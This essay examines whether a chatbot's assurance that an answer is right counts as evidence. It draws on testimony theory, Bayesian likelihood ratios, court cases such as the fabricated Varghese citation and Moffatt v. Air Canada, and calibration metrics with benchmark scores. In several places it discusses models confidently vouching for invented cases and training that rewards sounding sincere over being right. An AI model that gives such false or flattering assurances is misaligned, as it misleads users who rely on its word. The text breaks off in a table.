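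Human speech can work in this way too. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, describes a speaker whose standards are so high that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who has kept track of her speculations can reasonably believe something because she speculated it, even though she hasn't given her word or claimed to know. Her record justifies the belief, and by the same reasoning emphatic wording with a poor record is worth very little. Goldberg adds that the further a remark falls short of assertion, the more the hearer needs their own grounds for believing it, and that the same goes for a hearer who can't tell whether the remark is an assertion. Chatbot users often can't tell, so they especially need a record.

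Goldberg distinguishes relying on people from relying on instruments. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, reports his view that, when we judge the reliability of a belief based on testimony, the speaker's own thinking counts as part of the process. For instruments, Goldberg argues in *Epistemically engineered environments* that when a faulty reading misleads someone, their justification depends on whether the fault breaches an expectation they were entitled to have of the designers and manufacturers. Familiar manufacturing practices can also support trust in an instrument the user has never tested, which is how most people can trust a new kitchen thermometer. They could trust a new chatbot's "I'm sure" on the same basis only if its makers followed a comparable standard for when the phrase should appear.

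Freiman doubts that the instrument model fits chatbots. Philosophers who write about instruments ask whether a green light on a charger is reliable and whether we see it properly, but they pay little attention to what a message such as "the battery is full" means. A fuel gauge's movement also has a simple physical cause, whereas a chatbot's sentence comes from software and a vast amount of data. Freiman proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", to keep the focus on what the machine's words mean. But a sentence can indicate the truth whatever produced it, so these differences don't stop it from being evidence. The harder problem is that a fuel gauge measures one thing, while a chatbot can attach "yes, I'm sure" to an answer about anything.

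### Chatbots as advisers

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, argues for judging language models by their credibility and not only by their trustworthiness. On the usual philosophical account, a trustworthy adviser is reliable and also wishes you well, and a language model doesn't wish anyone well. A credible adviser knows the subject and aims at the truth. Löschke grants that a model can't aim at the truth either, so he looks for behaviour that could stand in for that aim. The model should not nudge users towards a choice or merely tell them what they want to hear, and it should mark where its expertise ends. The last two requirements matter for vouching because a model that confirms whatever the user hopes, or vouches for answers outside its competence, will vouch for many wrong answers.

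Löschke thinks users should add an AI's word to everything else they know, as part of their total evidence. So when ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* existed, the failed searches still counted as evidence that it didn't. Löschke rejects, for AI, the view some philosophers hold that an expert's word should replace the hearer's own reasons.

Löschke's view is not purely evidential, because he thinks reliability alone is not enough. A climber who has to get down before dark may rely on an old rope, but the rope doesn't give the climber a reason for anything, and advice does. A thermometer reading, however, is a reason to believe that it is cold, and the evidential view only needs a model's assurance to give reasons of that kind.

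John Greco, in an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), lists the instrument as one of four models for how people might come to know things from generative AI, alongside an artificial agent, an extension of the user and a member of a group. Greco suspects that different models suit different technologies, so he would not apply the evidential view to all of them.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. He treats the reliability of a system's outputs as the counterpart of a person's credibility, and an output marked as highly confident as the counterpart of an expert's assertion. A conclusion about people carries over to machines only if the features that support it have counterparts in the machine and no known difference blocks the inference.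 This method works well for choosing between two AI systems, since past record and bias help indicate which source is likely to be right, whether or not the sources are human.

This reasoning works less well for vouching. A person's emphatic assurance is informative partly because the person has something to lose by being wrong, and Bell lists exposure to the consequences among the human properties that AI systems lack. By his own test, then, we can't assume without checking that "I'm sure" means as much from a chatbot as from a colleague.

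### How much a "yes" adds

The evidential view lets us say exactly what users would have to find out. For example, an invented assistant's first answers to some kind of question are right 70% of the time. When users ask whether it is sure, it says "yes, I'm sure" for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

Out of a thousand answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The assistant vouches for 630 of the right ones and 210 of the wrong ones. Of the 840 answers that get a "yes", 630 are right, so a "yes" raises the chance that an answer is right only from 70% to 75%. A "no" changes the chance more, lowering it to about 44%, because 70 of the 160 answers that get a "no" are right.

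The general rule is easier to state in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. Looking only at the vouched-for answers keeps 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 90/70:

odds of being right after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | right) / P(yes | wrong)

Here P(yes | right) is the probability that the model says "yes" when its answer is right, and P(yes | wrong) is the same probability when its answer is wrong. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 9/7 in the example, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into 3 to 1, or 75%. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it also works for "I'm 95% confident" or any other reply in place of "yes". It makes Hume's second step more precise. A speaker's general reliability gives the odds before the vouch, but to weigh the vouch itself we need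 to compare how often the speaker vouches when right and when wrong.

The table keeps the starting point at 70% and varies the assistant's habits.

| Says "yes" to right answers | Says "yes" to wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance right after "yes" | Chance right after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 75% | 44% |
| 100% | 70% | 1.4 | 77% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 95% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | never says "no" |

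A vouch is strong evidence only if the model withholds it from most of its wrong answers, even if it vouches for every right one. P(yes | right) can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by P(yes | wrong). This makes even Craig Ball's small test informative. ChatGPT confirmed all eight of his non-existent cases. If it normally confirmed only two-thirds of such inventions, it would confirm eight in a row about 4% of the time, so the true rate was probably higher. At a rate of two-thirds or more, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.5, however often ChatGPT confirmed real cases.

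A model that always vouches has a ratio of 1, however accurate it is, so its "yes" doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. The model that was sure about every capital city had this problem. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is often right in spring, but you can't learn the temperature from it. A model that vouched for a random 60% of its answers would be no more useful than one that always vouched.

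How confident a user should be after hearing the same "yes" also depends on what else they know. Suppose that Schwartz, after several searches had failed to find *Varghese*, should have given it a 2% chance of being real. A "yes" with a ratio of 9/7 would have raised that to 2.6%. Even a "yes" from the much better assistant in the third row of the table would have raised it only to about 16%.

Users who are still uneasy often ask again. Suppose the second "yes" is independent of the first, meaning that right and wrong answers each get it at their usual rate, whatever the first reply was. The odds would then rise by a factor of 9/7 again, and the chance that the answer is right would reach about 79%. It would take nine such replies in all to pass 95%. If the assistant simply repeats its first reply, the chance stays at 75%. Between these two cases, the effect depends on how often a second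 "yes" follows the first when the answer is right and when it is wrong. If those figures were 98% and 95%, the second "yes" would add less than one percentage point. Full independence would be surprising, because both replies come from the same model.

All of this depends on having the two rates for the right kind of question, and it isn't obvious what kind that is. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, raises a version of this problem about Fred. It is accurate to say that Fred used the unreliable method of believing this woman about birds, and equally accurate to say that he used the reliable method of believing people whom his friend recommends.

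Whether a vouch is evidence can depend on which answers are counted together. Suppose that 600 of the assistant's thousand answers were about geography, that 525 of them were right, and that it vouched for all 600. The other 400 were about case law. Of these, 175 were right, and it vouched for 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The totals are the same as before, with 630 vouches for right answers and 210 for wrong ones. Yet anyone who knows which subject they asked about learns nothing from the "yes" about whether the answer is right. The vouches look informative in the totals only because the assistant vouches more in the subject where it is more often right. A single figure for how well a model's assurances work can therefore mislead a user with a question about one subject.

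### Treating a speaker as a thermometer

Faulkner accepts that we could learn about animals from Bertha if we "treat Bertha as a thermometer" and rely on her because her statements are reliable. But he denies that we normally learn from what people tell us in this way, since in the central cases they are telling us what they believe. Assurance theorists object more strongly. For Moran, believing a speaker is different from believing a statement, and anyone who consults a friend as they would a gauge does only the second, even though the friend has offered their word.

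A supporter of the evidential view can accept much of this as a description of friendship. It may well be rude to tell a host that you believe her because hosts who say "I'm sure" are right 95% of the time, but that rate is still evidence about whether there are nuts in the bowl. *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that many philosophers would call even an assurance in Moran's sense a distinctive kind of evidence.

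The likelihood ratio can also take account of the speaker's state of mind. Zimmerman thinks Lackey goes too far in setting speakers' minds aside, because most people who say things they don't believe are liars, flatterers and schemers, and sensible hearers watch for them. Honesty, care and fear of embarrassment all make a person less likely to say "I'm sure" when they are wrong, so a hearer who knows about them should give the words more weight. The speaker doesn't have to be free to lie, however. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot.

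The evidential view leaves out the standing to complain. If a friend gives me their word and turns out to be wrong, I can hold them responsible, which I can't do with a thermometer. That standing may be worth having even when it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. With a chatbot, it is worth having only if there is somebody to hold responsible.

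## Who stands behind a model's word

ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case, but it isn't obvious who, if anyone, gave him that assurance. It may have been ChatGPT, or it may have been OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, through its product. Or words may have appeared on a screen without anyone giving their word. On the assurance view, a vouch has its special worth only if a speaker takes responsibility for it, so if nobody did, Schwartz got nothing with that worth. On the evidential view, an assurance can be worth something without a speaker, but having one still helps, because people who will suffer for a false assurance tend to be more careful about giving it.

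### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Most users treat chatbots as speakers. As Petruzella (2026) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique*, they argue with chatbots, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed by evasive answers. People don't treat thermometers this way. Petruzella uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, who tells you things, and a mere source, from which you can only read things off. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that people who treat chatbots as informants on most subjects need a principled reason to stop doing so on others. That may be right about consistency, but users can be consistently mistaken about what they are dealing with. ChatGPT was not a colleague, even though Schwartz questioned it as he might have questioned one.

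*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives firmer grounds for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Developers adjust chatbots to produce true and informative sentences, and people keep using them because they often succeed, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech. A false sentence is acceptable in a short story a user requested but is an error in an answer to a factual question, which suggests that the answer presents something as fact. Advanced chatbots also behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend the claim, offer reasons for it, and often withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported.

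The usual objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions concern what goes on inside a speaker. Ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand have asserted nothing, because they neither understand the sentence nor mean to say it. Critics hold that the same is true of chatbots, or that chatbots have no beliefs to be sincere about, or that they can't keep track of what their listeners think.

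Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, put more weight on what happens to speakers who get things wrong. They set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. First, its outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means they are supposed to convey how things are. A network trained only to predict the next word fails this requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. Further training for correct or well-sourced answers may give them this function. Second, those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

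A false statement can bring a fine or a reprimand, but the ordinary penalty is that people believe the speaker less next time. Butlin and Viebahn count this loss of credibility as a sanction only if three conditions hold.

1. The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

They think chatbots meet the first condition, since people can learn how reliable a given chatbot is. Some may meet the second, because developers use human judgements of credibility to shape the model's later output. But they argue that current chatbots fail the third because these systems have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about some feature of itself or its surroundings.

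They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it would be odd to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

The example is persuasive about blame, but it also shows how much a hearer can get without blame, because the recalibrating thermometer is likely to be more accurate than an ordinary one. Someone who only wants to know the temperature has no reason to care whether the thermometer minds being wrong. The first condition is harder to meet for vouches than for answers. A user may have a fair idea of how often a chatbot is right, but few people note which answers it vouched for and later check whether those were right.

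### A toddler, a loudspeaker and a separate category

Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" seems to be doing something like what an older sibling does by saying "we went to the zoo". But the toddler has a shaky grasp of the words, little sense of what the listener knows, and no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and compare it to the first few steps of a child who is not quite a walker yet. They think chatbots proto-assert too, though with a different mix of strengths. For example, a chatbot probably understands the rules for making claims better than a toddler does. They take chatbots' failure on the third condition as a sign that chatbots are partway to asserting.

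They reply that a thermometer lacks nearly all the other abilities, such as explaining a reading, defending it, or switching to telling a story. If it gained those abilities one by one, they think, we would become less sure that it wasn't asserting anything. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, reject the idea that assertion comes in degrees. They hold that promising, betting and asserting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions", so it makes little sense to do one of them partly.

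Proto-assertion seems to me a fair description of how chatbots talk, but it doesn't do much to show that they can vouch for their answers. People can learn from a toddler's "zoo!", especially if they know where the family went that morning. They would not treat the toddler's "I'm sure" as a guarantee, because young children can't yet answer for what they say. That ability is also what chatbots most plainly lack. A speaker can have many of the abilities that go with assertion and still be unable to take on the responsibility the assurance view requires.

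Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots can't assert because they lack "discursive respect" for their listeners. A speaker has this respect if they are disposed to take the listener's aim in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly. Almotahari argues that people who pass on knowledge by giving their word are cooperating, and that cooperation requires discursive respect. This respect calls for respect in return, since someone who enjoyed the benefit without reciprocating would be freeloading. So if chatbots had it, we would owe it to them. Almotahari thinks we don't owe them this respect, and concludes that they lack it.

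Almotahari's argument depends heavily on the claim that we owe chatbots no such respect, which someone who already thinks they cooperate with us might deny. But it does offer a reply to Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn the same thing in both cases. Almotahari can reply that they learn it in different ways. He allows that language models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, without giving anyone their word. If so, the only reason to believe a model when it vouches for an answer would be its track record.

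Freiman has since proposed a separate category for such cases. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), he argues that standard theories exclude machines by assuming that a testifier has intentions, can be assessed as a responsible agent, and is a proper object of trust. He accepts that machines meet none of these requirements, and drops them. He counts an output as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, if an AI system generated it with no other human directly involved, and if receiving it is much like receiving testimony from a person. A text message from Freiman's brother is still human testimony when a phone reads it aloud. But a virtual assistant's report, drawn from World Health Organization data, that 2,414,347,324 doses of COVID-19 vaccine had been administered counts as AI-testimony, because nobody had thought of that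 sentence or decided to send it.

The category of AI-testimony is useful for sorting cases, but it offers little help in deciding when to believe them. Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony also requires the proposition to be true, but it doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a lucky guess could count as knowledge. The likeness to human speech doesn't help either, because a made-up citation can sound as human as a real one. Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system but leaves open how they share it. Because many people build and run a chatbot, it can be hard to say which of them should answer for a false sentence.

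Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within the make-believe. If so, "I stand behind this answer" binds nobody, much as a promise made on stage doesn't bind the actor. Williams and Bayne object that the theory treats chatbots like pocket calculators, which seems to miss a real difference. Users can still learn from a chatbot if it is a good prop for the make-believe, and Mallory thinks they do.

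### Speaking for somebody else

If the model can't take responsibility, somebody might take it on the model's behalf, as Nickel proposed in 2013. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. Philosophers call her a proxy and her father the principal. On the proxy view, a chatbot is in the daughter's position, and the principal is usually the company behind it. But Nickel thought the responsibility must lie with persons, with companies, "or with nobody at all".

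The view works well where someone has plainly decided to speak through a machine. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. Drivers who get a fine are right to think the department has fined them, because it stands behind whatever the system issues.

Williams and Bayne doubt that ordinary chatbots have a principal of this sort. The father had a particular request in mind, whereas nobody at OpenAI had considered whether *Varghese* was real. The company could in theory endorse everything its model produces, as the police department does. But that endorsement would already cover the first answer, so "yes, I'm sure" would add nothing to the company's commitment.

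They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only deliver a message, like someone reading out a prepared statement. Others have freedom to interpret what the principal would say, like a spokesperson, who does something wrong and can lose credibility by inventing a position for the company. If chatbots are like the first kind, the proxy view ignores how much they contribute to what they say. If they are like the second, they need the abilities and the openness to sanction that critics say they lack.

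Suppose a father sends his daughter to buy plain flour, and the shopkeeper asks her whether he is sure he wants plain. She can repeat his instructions, or she can run home and ask. If she just says "yes, he's sure", her father may reasonably object that he never said so. A chatbot's assurance about its own answer is usually like that "yes", except that there is no one behind the chatbot who could be asked.

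The user can be the principal too. Butlin and Viebahn consider people who use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf, which is close to what happened once LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief. The brief's claims about *Varghese* were then the lawyers' claims, and the judge could punish them for it. But this can't help a user who is still deciding whether to believe the chatbot, because if Schwartz was speaking through ChatGPT when it told him that the case existed, the only assurance he received was his own.

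*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a chatbot says. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when we would normally hold somebody responsible for an event, but nobody could have foreseen or controlled it. In an early example, a self-adjusting lift strands an executive on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. Löhr thinks the gap for speech is more personal. If a friend assures you that your bank opens on Sundays and you find it shut, you have a complaint against your friend that a passer-by doesn't have.

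Löhr imagines an advanced version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, they have a complaint against Amazon, and Alexa was only its proxy. If Alexa says that the sun is shining and it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which openly sold the device as still learning. Yet nobody else seems responsible for the remark. He concludes that we must either widen our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak.

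I don't think the warning about learning excuses Amazon as much as that. A company that sells a device to give people information, knowing that it will make mistakes, has in part chosen how many mistakes its customers will meet. It may not owe an apology for each wrong weather report, but it can be answerable for how often the device is wrong and how often it sounds sure when it is wrong. But widening the notion of responsibility would give the owner somebody to blame without making the device any more likely to be right. When Löhr's Alexa says "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future", the owner's best reason to believe it would be a fall in the number of mistakes.

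### A person to vouch for the machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a harsher conclusion from the same worry. They start from the widely shared view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, and add the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that making a claim is an action that commits the speaker to defend it and act in keeping with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave, hasn't grasped that commitment. If machines can't be responsible for their actions and asserting is an action, machines can't assert. Sparrow and Flenady infer that unless a human being vouches for the machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless".

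That last phrase looks too strong given their own main example. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but anyone who knows how it behaves can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and say that a person who draws such a conclusion is responsible for it. So the squawk is evidence, but the person can't shift responsibility to the parrot if the conclusion is wrong.

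On this account, a model's assurance that its answer is reliable doesn't help until a person vouches for the model, which is the reverse of what users expect. That person needs a way to tell whether the model is working properly and enough standing among their peers for others to rely on them. They don't have to understand how the model works internally; a long record of observing it can be enough. If someone challenges their claim, answering "the machine said so" doesn't justify it, though it may excuse the mistake.

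Sparrow and Flenady think we overlook this because someone has usually already vouched for our machines, so when we trust a machine we are really trusting a person. This is plausible for kitchen thermometers, but less so for a chatbot's "I'm sure".

### What companies take on

Chatbot makers have mostly declined to stand behind their models' answers. In its 2025 terms of use, OpenAI warned users that output might not always be accurate and that they should not rely on it as their only source of factual information. It capped its liability to each user at the greater of $100 or what they had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned in its consumer terms that an answer may be wrong even when its detail makes it look accurate, and told users to confirm answers independently before relying on them. Neither company made an exception for answers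 the model had vouched for, and a reply of "yes, I'm sure" is itself output covered by the same warnings.

Companies sometimes choose to stand behind their models' output. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised many of their business customers that they will cover certain copyright claims over what their models produce, but they have made no comparable general promise that the output will be true.

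Courts don't always let a company refuse to stand behind what its chatbot says. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, as another page of the website showed. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline denied the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

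Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

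This case supports the proxy view about as strongly as any case could, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and described the airline's own policy, which the airline could look up and change. The ruling is much less relevant to a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about somebody else's business. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt also won even though the chatbot never vouched for its answer. Air Canada was already responsible for that answer, so a further "yes, I'm sure" would at most have made it easier to show that relying on it was reasonable.

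In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, the maker of the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had given a journalist, Frederick Riehl, a false report that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation, and Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled on several grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. Riehl had soon worked out that it was false.

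In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany took a stricter line. In a preliminary order, it barred xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, from spreading a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Grok had posted the claim from its X account, and the court treated it as xAI's own statement.

Walters and Campact were the subjects of false statements and had not relied on them, so neither case settles what a maker owes to a misled user. The reasoning in *Walters* still bears on whether a company vouches for its chatbot's answers. A disclaimer protects the company by establishing that people shouldn't rely on what the chatbot says, and a company that succeeds with that defence can hardly be vouching for those answers. Users then see a general warning from the company that any answer may be wrong and a conflicting assurance from the model that this one is right.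 The company has promised very little, and only the company can be made to pay for breaking a promise.

### What a false assurance costs

People who give false assurances lose credibility. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one in which two witnesses testified about a car accident, one more confidently than the other. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but the confident witness had sounded sure about it and so lost the advantage on everything else.

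Later work by three of the same researchers, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, suggests that listeners are being quite sensible. In two more experiments, participants chose between opposing witnesses to an accident. The researchers conclude that people take confidence as a sign of being right when they have nothing else to go on, but that once people learn how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they go by that instead of by confidence or accuracy alone.

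*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains why such a penalty might exist. Speakers can abuse their listeners' trust, so listeners need some reason to accept what they hear. A speaker who sounds confident gives them one by accepting a greater loss if the message is unreliable. In the paper's experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one, and when the advice turned out to be bad, trust in the confident adviser fell further. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) states the general principle that commitment makes a message more acceptable, and that the more committed speakers are, the more they lose if they are wrong.

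The penalty for misplaced confidence depends on listeners paying attention. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults penalized informants whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not. Adults also used this information less when they had a second task at the same time. Someone using a chatbot in the middle of other work is in much the same position.

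All of these experiments measured how listeners react. They didn't test whether speakers who expect the reaction give fewer false assurances, though it would be surprising if it made no difference. A simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose that vouching brings a speaker some benefit, such as the listener's approval, whether or not the answer is right. If the answer is wrong and someone finds out, the speaker suffers a loss. Vouching then pays when

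benefit > (1 − p) × d × loss

where p is the chance that the answer is right and d is the chance that a false assurance comes to light. If the loss is ten times the benefit and every false assurance comes to light, it pays to vouch only for answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. If half of them come to light, the threshold falls to 80%. If only one in ten does, it pays to vouch for anything that has any chance at all of being right.

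The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* complains that machine-written text lacks this kind of stake, and argues that anyone who publicly asserts something should put some reputation on it. A model has no reputation that it minds losing, as Butlin and Viebahn argue. But the calculation doesn't require the loss to hurt, so a well-designed penalty could replace a guilty conscience in keeping answers true. During training, the benefit could be the score that a grader gives to a reassuring reply, and the loss could be the points that the grader takes off for a false one. Training would then push the model towards vouching only above the threshold, just as pressing the button improves the thermometer.

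Whether real training penalties do this depends largely on d. A grader who doesn't look up *Varghese* can't take points off for it, and may well prefer a firm "yes" to a hesitant answer. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human feedback has this fault because it rewards models more for seeming sincere than for having the evidence. This argument about incentives applies to graders who judge how a reply sounds, whereas a grader with a list of real cases would catch every false "yes" about a citation.

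Training penalties also differ from a person's reputation in when they act. A lawyer who has just vouched for a fake case will be more careful the next morning. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between correction that a model inherits from its training and live correction, in which a newly discovered error can change the system's current output. Once training has stopped, the model keeps whatever caution it has acquired, but a new mistake changes nothing unless the model learns of it some other way, such as through a search tool or a later round of training. After the court found that *Varghese* did not exist, ChatGPT could have given the next lawyer the same assurance about it.

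The company does have interests, and it can lose customers. But that discourages false assurances only if users discover the error, hold the assurance against the company and have a better alternative. Each user sees only a few of the model's assurances, and the witness experiments suggest that users will tend to take its confidence at face value until they find an error. Some will be grateful for the reassurance and never learn that it was false. When a user does find out and cancels a subscription, the company can't easily tell from its sales whether that user would have stayed if the model had given the same wrong answer but admitted to being unsure.

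## Whether stated confidence tracks being right

Researchers can test a claim such as "I'm 95% confident", though a single user can't. They ask a model many questions whose answers they know, have it give a percentage confidence for each answer, and compare those percentages with how often its answers are right.

Stated confidence can track being right in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model is calibrated, 95% of the answers it marks "95%" are right, and so are 60% of those it marks "60%". Discrimination is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. To illustrate, suppose two assistants give the same five answers but attach different confidence levels to them.

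| Capital of | Answer from both | Right? | Assistant A states | Assistant B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | yes | 60% | 99% |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 60% | 90% |
| Canada | Ottawa | yes | 60% | 99% |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | no | 60% | 90% |
| Peru | Lima | yes | 60% | 99% |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated on these questions, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and three of the five are right. A newcomer may learn from that number how good it is at capitals, but can't use it to pick out the two mistakes. Assistant B is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Someone who had studied its record would reject every answer marked "90%", while someone new to it would probably believe that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul.

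### Three ways to score the numbers

In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, p is the confidence stated for an answer (as a fraction), and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect score is 0, and stating 50% confidence every time gives 0.25. Assistant A scores 0.24, while Assistant B scores 0.32 because each wrong answer it marked "90%" is scored 0.81.

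The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states q. The expected penalty is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

Only the last term depends on the stated number, and it is smallest when q equals c, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, c(1 − c), depends on the answer itself and shrinks as the answer becomes nearly certain to be right. A model can therefore get a good Brier score partly by giving answers that are more likely to be right.

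Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, and n is the number of answers in each. An ECE of 0.10 means the stated numbers are off by about ten percentage points on average. Assistant A's ECE is 0. All of Assistant B's numbers fall in the top bin, where it averages 95.4% confidence and gets 60% right, so its ECE is 0.354. With a separate bin for each number it would be 0.366, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can also reach zero by stating its overall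 accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Assistant A does.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination:

AUROC = P(right answer has the higher number) + ½ × P(the numbers are equal)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. Assistant A gets 0.5, no better than a coin flip, and Assistant B gets a perfect 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all equally keeps the same score, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

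### What researchers have measured

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the main early studies of models' stated confidence. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that when models were trained on human feedback, the confidence they stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were generally overconfident when they stated a number.

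The same problem persists in some later models but not others. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude 4 series up to Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. The questions were split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, particular words from well-known books, and things a model had no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. For each question, the model chose one of four options and rated its confidence from 0 to 100, having been told that 25 meant a pure guess.

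Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who picked options at random and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that.

But random guessing is an odd standard for models that got well over half the questions right. A more informative baseline is the score each model would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. That score is c(1 − c), where c is that accuracy. The last column gives it for some of the participants.

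| | Share right | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
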